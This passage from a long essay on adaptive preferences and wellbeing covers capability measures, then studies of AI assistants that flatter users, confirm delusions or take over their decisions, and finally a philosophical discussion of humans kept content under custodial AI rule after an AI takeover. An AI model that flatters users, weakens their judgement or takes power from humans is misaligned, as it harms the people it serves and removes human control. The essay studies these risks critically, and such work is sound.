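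It also matters whether anyone gains from the contentment. A stroke has no purpose that a patient's acceptance could serve, but a prison is easier to run if the prisoners are resigned to it. The governor therefore has a reason to encourage resignation and to publicise it when inspectors visit. This makes hidden influence more likely and reports of contentment less trustworthy. But a gain to someone else does not by itself make a preference defective. A decent employer benefits when her staff enjoy their jobs, yet their enjoyment passes Colburn's test because they could find out everything she had done to make the work enjoyable and go on enjoying it for the same reasons.

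The difference that most favours this prisoner is that he can leave, whereas most paralysed people can't choose to walk. His decision to stay is better evidence than a satisfaction score from someone who is locked in. A contented subject of a ruler whom nobody can remove has no such choice. She may honestly say that she would vote to keep the ruler, but she has never had to make that decision with anything at stake.

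Even so, one offer after 45 years is a poor test, because he would lose nearly everything he has by leaving. Even a trial year outside might not settle the matter. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that some experiences change people so much that the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another. The prisoner may be right at 65 that release would destroy what he cares about, yet at 67, living near the sea with new friends, he might be appalled that he had nearly refused it. It is not obvious which judgement should count for more.

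The table applies each test to his refusal.

| Test | What it asks about the prisoner | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Did he adjust without noticing, or set out to make a life inside? | Defective only if he adjusted without noticing |
| Colburn | Could he learn why he wants to stay and still want it for that reason? | Sound if he admits what he has lost, defective if he has to deny it |
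| Bruckner | Would he endorse the preference on reflection? | Probably sound |
| Sumner | Is his contentment informed, and are his values his own? | Doubtful, because prison shaped his adult values |
| Khader | Does staying conflict with basic flourishing, and would he choose differently in better conditions? | Defective if a home and company would change his mind |
| Begon | Was he free when he came to prefer prison? | No guide to what prisoners are owed, but perhaps a good guide to his own interests |
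| Baber | Would he prefer a good life outside if he could have one? | Probably not deformed, since the life on offer is a poor one |
| Dorsey | Is anything wrong apart from the adaptation? | Sound unless ignorance, fear or something else is at fault |

Most of these verdicts depend on facts that a satisfaction score doesn't measure, such as how he came to feel this way and what he thinks awaits him outside. The parole board could learn some of these facts by improving its offer. If it offered him a furnished flat near people he knew, several long visits beforehand and a right to return within a year, a second refusal would be much harder to explain as ignorance or as a choice between two bad options. The refusal might still result from 45 years of training in obedience, and the tests would still disagree on that point. But none of the tests gives the board a reason to withdraw the offer because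 he has refused it.

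## Measuring capabilities alongside satisfaction

If deprived people lower their standards, as Sen argued, they should report fewer problems than an outside observer would find. Researchers have looked for signs of this in people's reports of illness, their satisfaction with income and their aspirations. They have also designed questionnaires about capabilities, or what people are able to do, so that they can compare the answers with how satisfied people are.

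### Reported illness in India

Sen's best-known evidence is a comparison of Indian states, published in 2002 as *Health: perception versus observation*. Kerala had the highest literacy and the longest life expectancy, about 74 years, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. People in states such as Bihar died younger and had poor schools and medical care, yet they reported the least illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans when the two were compared disease by disease. Sen thought that education and access to doctors make people better at recognising illness, while many people in Bihar see treatable conditions as a natural part of life.

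The difference has since grown. Kerala's rate rose from 112 per thousand people in 1995 to 294 in 2018, while the national rate rose only from 56 to 79, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*. The difference doesn't seem to depend on how surveys define illness. In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) found that Kerala stayed well above the national average and Bihar well below it through sixty years of surveys, even though early surveys counted people as ill if they could not carry on their normal activities and later ones counted any departure from physical or mental wellbeing.

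But Keralans may also have more illness to report. Fewer of them die young, so more reach the ages at which chronic disease is common. In a study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues cite, the odds of reporting an ailment were more than four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults. The same study found that the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending ones, which fits Sen's explanation better.

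*Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) tested Sen's idea on individuals instead of states. People with little education reported more illness, whereas they should report less if disadvantaged people fail to notice it. Those with no schooling had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting sickness in the past 15 days compared with people with post-secondary education. Srinivasan and colleagues also found more reported illness among disadvantaged people in data from 2014.

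These results count against the claim that poor Indians report less illness than rich ones. Sen needs only the weaker claim that poor Indians report less illness than they have. Suppose 40 in every 100 uneducated people are ill but only half of them realise it, while 10 in every 100 educated people are ill and all of them know it. The uneducated group will report twice as much illness as the educated group, even though half of its ill members don't report being ill.

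To find out whether this happens, researchers have to examine people as well as question them. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's answers with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the answers substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. This supports Sen's view that self-reports miss real illness, but it is weak evidence of adaptation. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so people who have never had it measured fail to report it because they don't know they have it, not because they are resigned to it. Researchers have found similar gaps between self-reports and test results in rich countries.

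Overall ratings of health are closer to satisfaction scores. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) compared older people's ratings with more objective signs of disability and illness. The region where women lived generally affected how they perceived their health, which suggests that people's standards depend partly on their surroundings.

### Income and aspirations

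In 2005 Tania Burchardt used ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey to test whether people's satisfaction with their finances depends only on their present income. She compared people on the same income whose earlier incomes had differed. If only present income mattered, someone who had earned £20,000 a year for a decade would be as satisfied as someone who had come to that income from a higher or lower one.

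Over the longer periods, people whose income had fallen were less satisfied than those with steady incomes, while people whose income had risen were no more satisfied. Burchardt concluded that people get used to rises in income much more than to falls. The year-to-year results were odder, since people whose income had just risen were also less satisfied than those with steady incomes.

The long-run pattern is a problem for anyone who wants to use satisfaction to decide who needs help. If one person has always earned £20,000 and another used to earn more but now earns the same, satisfaction scores would direct help to the second. Burchardt thought that an objective standard, such as a list of capabilities, would avoid this. She allowed for changes in family size and disability, but someone whose income has fallen may also still be paying off debts from when they earned more, and so really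 be worse off.

Researchers also dispute whether people adapt to income at all. Kaiser's *People do Not Adapt* used later British data and three decades of German data, and found no sign that the effect of an income change on life satisfaction faded. If that is right, life satisfaction continues to reflect a low income for as long as it lasts, and Sen's argument is weaker for money than for health or education.

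Adaptation could also affect what people hope for. In one project, a group of poor women discussed and examined their aspirations, then worked to achieve them. The researchers found no evidence that the aspirations had shrunk to fit the women's circumstances, in line with Clark's review of research in poor countries. However, they thought the project itself might be the reason, because it encouraged the women to reflect and act. The project therefore shows that low aspirations need not be permanent, but not how common they are among people who have not had such encouragement.

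In *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets*, Burchardt argues that Sen's objection to measuring satisfaction applies equally to measuring how far people achieve their own goals. The paper uses data on the ambitions of young Britons, whose choices about education varied with past deprivation. A girl who never considered university, for example, does not fall short of her goals by not going.

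### Asking people what they can do

Most surveys record functionings, such as whether someone took a holiday. To measure capabilities, researchers need to know whether the person could have taken one. In *Capabilities and Well-Being*, Anand, Hunter and Smith (2005) searched the British panel for suitable questions and found 28 with some connection to Nussbaum's list. One of the best was whether people would like a week's annual holiday but could not afford one.

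Anand and colleagues turned the answers into 51 indicators for about 12,000 adults. Together these explained 37% of the variation in women's life satisfaction and 35% in men's. Those figures overstate how much opportunities matter, because many of the indicators came from a questionnaire that screens for psychiatric disorder. For example, one of the strongest predictors of low satisfaction was feeling much less happy than usual, which is not a lost opportunity. The holiday question is more informative. In a model that tried to allow for personality, people who did not have to go without a holiday were about 0.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale. A voting indicator had no detectable link with satisfaction, but nearly all British adults can vote, so this result can't show how losing the vote would affect satisfaction.

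Health economists have since designed questionnaires specifically for capabilities. The ICECAP-A, for adults, has five questions, which its designers based on interviews with the British public. They cover:

- stability, or being able to feel settled and secure
- attachment, or being able to have love, friendship and support
- autonomy, or being able to be independent
- achievement, or being able to achieve and progress
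- enjoyment, or being able to have enjoyment and pleasure

Each question has four possible answers. For autonomy, they run from "I am able to be completely independent" down to "I am unable to be at all independent".

To combine the five answers into one score, researchers need to know how much each is worth. Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument*, showed 413 British adults a series of imaginary lives, each described by one answer to each question. A life might combine complete independence with very little friendship. People picked the best and the worst thing about each life, and the researchers inferred the value of an answer from how often people chose it. In their model, the chance that someone picks answer *i* as the best of the five is

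P(i is best) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

where vᵢ is the value of that answer and the sum runs over all five answers in that life. For the worst choice, every v changes sign. Flynn and colleagues then rescaled the values so that the five lowest answers add up to 0 and the five highest add up to 1.

| Attribute | Full capability | Second level | Third level | No capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.222 | 0.192 | 0.101 | −0.001 |
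| Attachment | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.024 |
| Autonomy | 0.188 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.006 |
| Achievement | 0.181 | 0.159 | 0.091 | 0.021 |
| Enjoyment | 0.181 | 0.154 | 0.069 | −0.003 |

A person's score is the sum of one number from each row. Steps between the lower levels add more than steps between the higher ones. Going from no independence to independence in a few things adds 0.077, while going from independence in many things to complete independence adds 0.032.

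### How far capability and satisfaction agree

People with more capabilities tend to be more satisfied. In *Capability of well-being*, Baji, Farkas and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,568 Hungarian adults under 65. Respondents' scores on the ICECAP-A, a capability questionnaire, correlated at 0.45 with the Satisfaction With Life Scale and at 0.52 with a single rating from 0 to 10. Baji and colleagues cite earlier studies that found correlations with the satisfaction scale of 0.68 in the United Kingdom and 0.66 in Germany. For older people in the UK, who answered a separate version of the questionnaire, the correlation was 0.72, according to *Does the ICECAP-O cover the physical, mental and social functioning*.

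Squaring these correlations shows that capability and satisfaction share between a fifth and a half of their variation. Many people could therefore be satisfied with few capabilities, but this doesn't show that they have adapted. Random error in either questionnaire also lowers a correlation, while a cheerful temperament may raise it by making a person's answers to both more positive.

In Hungary, autonomy was the capability least related to satisfaction, correlating at 0.17 with the five-item scale, compared with about 0.3 for each of the others. It also had the weakest relationship in Germany and the UK. We would expect this if people adapt to dependence more readily than to loneliness or insecurity, but also if independence matters less to them or if few people in the surveys lacked it. In a British survey of 418 adults, only about 12% described themselves as independent in just a few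 things or in none.

The same survey, analysed in *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* (Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues, 2012), also asked about freedom. Agreement that "I can do the things in life I want to do" correlated at 0.54 with capability scores but only 0.30 with happiness, so the capability questions seem to capture something about freedom that a happiness question largely misses. This comparison slightly overstates the capability questions' advantage, because the happiness question had only three possible answers, and such coarse measures tend to have weaker correlations.

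In the World Happiness Report's analyses, countries where more people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives tend to have higher average scores on the life-evaluation ladder, even after adjusting for income and several other differences.

This evidence can't show that actual freedom makes people satisfied. Countries where people feel free may have other advantages that the analysis leaves out, and content people may be more likely to call themselves free. The question also has the same weakness as the OECD's autonomy item, because people who have adapted to very little freedom may be satisfied with it. A country full of such people would strengthen the correlation even though they were content without freedom.

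### Two people with the same satisfaction

Suppose the resident of the closed institution and the shopkeeper, who both rate their lives 8 out of 10, fill in the ICECAP-A. The resident feels completely secure and has a lot of friendship and enjoyment, but she can achieve things in only a few areas of life and has no independence. The shopkeeper is completely independent and has the second-highest level of stability, achievement and enjoyment, but only a little friendship.

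With the official weights, the resident scores 0.222 + 0.228 + 0.006 + 0.091 + 0.181 = 0.73, and the shopkeeper scores 0.192 + 0.096 + 0.188 + 0.159 + 0.154 = 0.79. The capability scores therefore show a difference that the satisfaction scores do not, although which person scores higher depends on the weights.

Flynn and colleagues found that their respondents fell into two groups. One group of 216 people cared most about attachment, and the other 197 people cared most about stability, closely followed by autonomy. The table shows the same answers scored with each group's values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last row leaves out autonomy.

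| Weights | Resident | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Group that valued attachment most | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Group that valued stability and autonomy most | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| No weight on autonomy | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The two groups disagree about whether friendship can make up for a loss of independence, and the official weights simply average their values. Nussbaum would reject this trade-off. Under the official weights, someone with no independence and full marks for everything else would score 0.82, which is higher than the shopkeeper's score.

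### Whose list and whose standards

The choice of questions matters as much as the weights. None of the five questions covers whether people have any say over who governs them. The people whose interviews shaped the autonomy question wanted to be their own person and not a liability to others, according to *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?* Someone living contentedly under a generous dictator could therefore score a perfect 1. Nussbaum chose the items on her list herself and included political control, which avoids this gap but invites the charge of paternalism.

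A list drawn from interviews also reflects the people interviewed. Researchers who adapted the ICECAP-A for China replaced "love" and "friendship" with "kindness", according to *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases*. That study still scored Chinese parents with British weights because China had none of its own. Baji and colleagues also used British weights in Hungary. Flynn and colleagues had recommended that other countries estimate their own weights.

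Adaptation can also affect the answers. The holiday question asks whether people want a holiday that they can't afford. A poor man who has stopped wanting one has to answer no, and Anand and colleagues' indicator counts him the same as someone who can afford to go every year. The ICECAP for older people has the same weakness, since its highest answer on attachment is "I can have all of the love and friendship that I want", as quoted in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*. Someone who has given up on friendship could truthfully choose that answer.

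The adult version leaves out the words "that I want", but people still have to decide what counts as being independent. If the resident came to think that choosing her own clothes and books made her "independent in a few things", her score would rise from 0.73 to 0.81, above the shopkeeper's, even though the door was still locked. This is much like rescaling in satisfaction scores. Researchers can get more reliable answers by asking about specific facts, such as whether she could leave tomorrow without permission, and then checking the institution's rules, but such questions cover less than a general question about independence.

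The weights may have adapted too. Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier people put less value on attachment and more on stability and autonomy, but could not tell which came first. People who care little for company may end up with less of it, but lonely people may also have come to value company less because they can't have it. In the second case, a survey of people deprived of something would produce weights that made the deprivation look minor.

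Finally, it is unclear how much an unwanted option should count. If every option counted equally, a fifty-first brand of soap in the institution's shop would be worth as much to the resident as a right to leave. The official weights avoid this by using the public's values, so her lack of independence lowers her score by 0.18 whether or not she minds. Under her own present values, it might not lower her score at all, and she would score 0.89 compared with the shopkeeper's 0.74. Using her own values would let adaptation affect the measure again, but using the public's would also lower the score of a monk who gave up his independence after careful thought.

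An option can also be worth having as insurance. A resident may want to leave one day, and even if she never does, the staff have more reason to treat her well if she is able to leave. On this view, an unlocked door is valuable even if nobody uses it, but an extra choice of soap is not. However, the door's value depends on how the staff would behave if it were locked, and researchers could not learn that by asking residents what they are able to do.

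## User approval and autonomy in present-day use of AI

Many people already ask AI systems whom to trust and what to do, and some of them rate the answers. Researchers can separately assess whether each conversation was likely to weaken the user's judgement, then check whether users rated such conversations higher or lower than others.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, an AI assistant, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

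### What counted as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. After talking to an AI, she might wrongly believe that the area is degraded scrubland. She might know the facts but yield to pressure to put the economy first, although she cares more about wildlife. Or she might be clear about the facts and her values but, short of time, submit an AI-written public comment that misstates her position.

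This loss differs from the one that concerned Sen and Nussbaum. Sharma and colleagues say that even prisoners can be empowered, in the paper's sense, if they understand their situation and act on their own values within it. The resident of the closed institution could therefore be empowered while still confined. Losing a skill isn't disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately or live by their values, so someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered. This definition is closer to Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous than to a list of capabilities.

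Transcripts rarely show what a user deeply values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

### How often it happened

A small AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as ordinary help with coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. The approximate rates in the table come from a summary by Anthropic and are shares of all 1.5 million conversations.

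| Potential distortion | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

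Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in about 8% of them, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software. Users had usually invited it by asking questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and they seldom objected to the answers.

The researchers checked Opus's ratings against a person's ratings of 50 conversations. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because there are only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the person on everything except severe cases.

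Fifty conversations are also too few to test how well a model detects rare events. The study found about 1,140 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. If Opus had wrongly given that rating to 1 in 150 of the conversations it reviewed, almost two thirds of the 1,140 would be errors. The study could also have missed cases, because the first filter discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential when the researchers tested it. They describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

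Some conversations contained signs of actual harm, beyond the potential for disempowerment. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and to have acted against their own values in about 1 in 5,600. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These counts probably miss many cases, because people who regret something a month later have little reason to return to the same conversation and say so.

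### Higher approval, except after regret

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to 563,612 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion. The researchers plot the difference but do not state its size in the text. It cannot exceed about 20 percentage points, because the overall share is 79.8%.

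Part of the difference may come from timing. The thumbs-up share rose from about 74% in late 2024 to about 83% a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, so flagged conversations came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. This could explain up to about four points of the difference. The researchers report that the pattern held across topics, but they do not report a similar check by month.

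It is also unclear whether users liked these conversations *because* they handed over their judgement, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Some may have had good reason to be pleased. For example, a man who asks Claude to word every difficult message to his wife could be flagged for delegating too much, even if each message expresses exactly what he means.

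The finding shows that user satisfaction ratings and a measure of autonomy can move in opposite directions. A company that judged Claude only by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have counted the flagged conversations as better than average. If users had noticed and disliked what was happening in those conversations, the ratings should have been lower.

When users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell below the baseline if there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, but stayed above it if users had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money, and most still held the belief.

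The way the researchers identified these cases partly explains the contrast. One sign of a distorted action was regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Signs of a distorted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people make. The result for value judgements is the weakest, because the researchers found no such cases among the 1.5 million conversations and no confirmed example to test their classifier on.

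Even so, the result for beliefs illustrates a limit of approval ratings. People can rate bad advice poorly only after they realise it was bad, and a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy may never realise this.

Companies use human preferences to train AI models, so the researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each and looked at which scored best. Choosing replies by score made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so the preference model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers or correct for it.

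### Experiments on approval and independence

Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of an AI can test whether agreeable replies themselves raise approval, which the thumbs data cannot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model, which tended to flatter and agree, or a less agreeable one. The sycophantic replies made people trust the model more, rate its responses more highly and feel more inclined to use it again. They also made people less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in a hypothetical case and 10% in a live chat.

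People may value sycophantic replies mainly for how the replies make them feel. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

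Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, asked 401 people to write about things they were grateful for. An AI suggested the next words to some of them and only asked others questions to help them think. People who received suggestions found the tool easier to use and their mood improved more, while people who received questions felt more strongly that the text was their own. Among those offered suggestions, people who accepted more of them liked the experience better but felt less in control, though this is only a correlation. The study measured how independent people felt, but not what they could do without help.

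Measuring people's skill after the AI is removed is a more demanding test. In the second experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 585 adults worked through fraction problems, about half of them with an AI that would give the answers if asked. The AI group did better until the researchers removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for answers, who solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But people chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways.

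That is a small loss after about fifteen minutes, and it doesn't show what years of use would do. The result also illustrates why skill and autonomy need separate measures. Someone who gets worse at fractions has not been disempowered in Sharma's sense, unless they need fractions to understand their situation or to live as they want.

Independence and enjoyment can also fall together. In *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), people interpreted poems and could look at an AI's interpretations. Those who relied on the AI wrote interpretations that scored closer to the AI's, but they enjoyed the task less and had less confidence in their abilities. Working out a meaning was probably much of the pleasure for them. People may therefore resist handing over activities they value for their own sake, and be happier to hand over decisions they find stressful.

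### Approval of a chat and wellbeing over a month

Users give a thumbs-up to a single conversation, so their approval could easily differ from their life satisfaction. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured both approval and wellbeing for a month. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to vary how strongly its responses encouraged a relationship with the user. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

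At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cool ones. Yet people with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they were more eager to seek AI companionship in the future. Their emotional health after four weeks was no better than that of people who had talked to a cool version.

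Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They measured wanting by how sad people felt at the end of conversations. This sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of the increase may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye. Anyone who chose a model by the first day's ratings would have overestimated how much people would like it a month later, and the choice would not have improved users' wellbeing.

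### Feeling more capable

Daily users often judge AI more by what it seems to do for them than by whether it is right. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore. In 2025, participants recorded video diaries of their AI use, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Google, which makes a competing chatbot, funded the study.

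People most often reported that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. This benefit could outweigh serious failures. Rhonda, a business owner, relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80% and had helped her leave a religious cult. People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains, while a young man who already felt in control of his life reported none.

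Beacock and colleagues did not test whether participants had really become more capable, and they warn that some of the gains may be illusory. Several participants also had doubts. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, noticed he was tempted to ask it for a simple sum and worried about "getting dumb". The sample included only daily AI users, so it would have missed anyone who tried AI but gave up because it made them feel helpless.

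Most participants felt no more able to influence the job market, the government or AI itself. One German actor spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. So people can become more confident in running their own lives without gaining any of the political control on Nussbaum's list. A question about whether they feel capable would measure only the increase in confidence.

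### Users who can stop

Like the prisoner who turned down release, all these people were free to leave, so their approval counts for more than a captive's. One of Beacock's participants switched to a rival chatbot as soon as his usual one got stuck. But that freedom is also a reason not to assume that people would be equally content with an AI they had not chosen. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Only those who had asked for an AI rated its support above a human's. Talking to the AI still made people more willing to choose one next time, including those who had wanted a human.

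## Whether contented humans under AI rule would be well off

Under custodial AI rule, AI systems would keep humans safe and provided for, but humans could neither direct nor remove them. People could not opt out of this arrangement in the way they can stop using a chatbot they dislike. No such regime exists, so researchers cannot study people who are content under one. Whether such people would be well off depends partly on how they became content and partly on which theory of wellbeing is right.

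### What people would lose

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power *over* others, the ability to get them to act in ways they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do things, the ability to act in a wide range of ways. AI systems could incapacitate people, leaving them unable to feed themselves, form relationships or build meaningful lives. They could also dominate people by having illegitimate power over them, or disenfranchise humanity so that it has no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

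Custodial AI rule would disenfranchise people completely, but it need not greatly limit what they can do. Bales points out that to be safe from humans, an AI might only have to deny them a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. People might even be able to do more in their daily lives than they can now.

It is less clear whether such an AI would dominate people. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their benefit. Bales considers one view on which power over people is domination unless it is used for their benefit. On that view, an AI that really ruled for humans' sake would not dominate them.

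Defenders of republican liberty, an old idea unrelated to the American party, disagree. *Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts it with the more familiar idea that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. On the republican view, people are also unfree if someone has arbitrary power to interfere, even if that person never does. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this view to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once said of future machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets", and Sparrow replies that pets are still pets even if their owners are kind.

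If an AI ruler would dominate humans, they would be unfree in this sense, but it takes a further argument to show that their lives would be worse. An all-powerful god would dominate humans in the same way, yet few believers think they would be better off without one. How much people would lose also depends on what they have now, since a woman who already lives under a cruel dictator has no political control to lose.

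### Why some people expect this future and would accept it

The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents survival with a good quality of life but no control as a likely outcome if companies soon build AI that can develop technology without human help. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them, but a mature superintelligence would want nothing from humans, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. It would need to care about humans only slightly to keep them well, because doing so would take very little of its resources. Similarly, people today would presumably not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if they could save it with few resources and no risk. Humans would not get a large share of the universe's matter, because matter is scarce even for a superintelligence.

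One reader of the post thought the balance very fragile, since an AI that cared a little less would let humans die out and one that cared a little more would share power with them. Another objected that even easy favours often go undone. Leaving enough sunlight for the Earth might take as small a share of a superintelligence's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but most people never get a couple of dollars from a billionaire. Others replied that humans do spend a little on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), which lists a "benevolent dictator" among the ways a superintelligence might govern, also describes the resources needed to keep humans happy as negligible, but this does not show that an AI would choose to spend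 them.

Some writers think people could live with AI rule, or at least take the idea seriously. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who devote themselves to the interests of ants. In one scenario, the humans spread across the galaxy but leave the anthills alone and protect them from disease, volcanoes and meteorites, and the ants never learn what a planet is. Conitzer suggests that "maybe we can settle for that", but only if we acknowledge what we would be missing.

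The forum comment *If you're not supposed to end up as a pet* questions whether being a pet conflicts with human values. Most people grew up in the care of parents much more powerful than they were, and the commenter expects them to have more good associations with this than bad ones.

Parents, however, usually intend their power over their children to end. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French political writer, on a government that would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". Tocqueville thought its authority would resemble a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it would instead keep them in "perpetual childhood". Whether that would be bad for people who enjoyed it is the same question the contented resident raises, on a larger scale.

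### Four ways to be content under an AI

Suppose that people in four situations all sincerely rate their lives 8 out of 10 under AI rule, and that an 8 means what it means today. Some are adults who remember when humans governed themselves. Some were born after the AI took over. Some are content because the AI deliberately made them so, with drugs or by carefully choosing what they see and hear. The rest agreed to AI rule and can revoke their consent.

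| Group | Hedonism | Preference theories | Authentic happiness | Capability views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember freedom | Well off now, though the transition may have hurt | Worse off if they still want control | Probably well off if the AI has not misled them | Deprived of political control |
| Born under the AI | Well off | Well off by their present desires, unclear by informed ones | Depends on whether they learned to question the AI | Deprived of political control, perhaps without knowing it |
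| Engineered contentment | Well off while it lasts | Well off, unless induced desires don't count | Their contentment is not evidence that they are well off | Deprived of political control and probably of planning their own lives |
| Revocable consent | Well off and better protected | Well off | Well off if they know what they agreed to | Not deprived, if they can revoke it in practice |

For a hedonist, these people's wellbeing depends only on how they feel, so how they became content matters only if it affects their feelings.

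Adults who remember self-government would probably keep wanting it, just as the colostomy patients and most of the Arizona prisoners still minded what they had lost. A preference theorist would then say that these adults had an important desire frustrated, however satisfied they were.

The comparison with prisoners may overstate how much people would mind losing political control. A prisoner feels the loss of liberty every day, while a single vote among millions rarely changes anything, and many of the AI users Beacock's team interviewed already felt unable to influence their government. Some adults might stop wanting political control because it had never meant much to them.

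Sumner holds that satisfaction counts toward wellbeing only if it is informed and autonomous. On this view, the contentment of adults who had lived both with and without AI rule would be fairly convincing evidence that they were well off, provided they had formed their values before the AI had any influence over them. Their contentment would become suspect if everything they knew about the AI came from the AI.

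People born under the AI are like the orphan monk who has never seen life outside the monastery. They have no frustrated desire for self-government, so they are well off according to a simple preference theory. On a theory based on informed desires, their wellbeing depends on what they would want if they knew more. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work this out for ants and has to decide whether they would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that such questions have answers, because ants would have to be different from what they are to understand the options.

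People born under an AI could read about self-government and understand it fairly easily. They might find it harder to judge what the AI could be doing for them but isn't. If they can't imagine a better arrangement, their endorsement of the present one is weak evidence that it is the best available.

Whether their values are autonomous is also hard to judge, since everyone gets values from an upbringing they did not choose. Under Sumner's theory, the answer probably depends on whether the AI's schools taught children to criticise the AI and gave them the facts they needed to do so. Capability theorists would not need to settle this, because they think people can lack something important without missing it.

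The theories differ most clearly on engineered contentment. If a hundred people want to leave an island, an AI can build them a boat or make them want to stay, and the second might take fewer resources. On a simple preference theory, both solutions leave everyone satisfied. Many preference theorists would therefore discount desires that someone else induced, but then they need a way to tell these from desires that people merely picked up from others.

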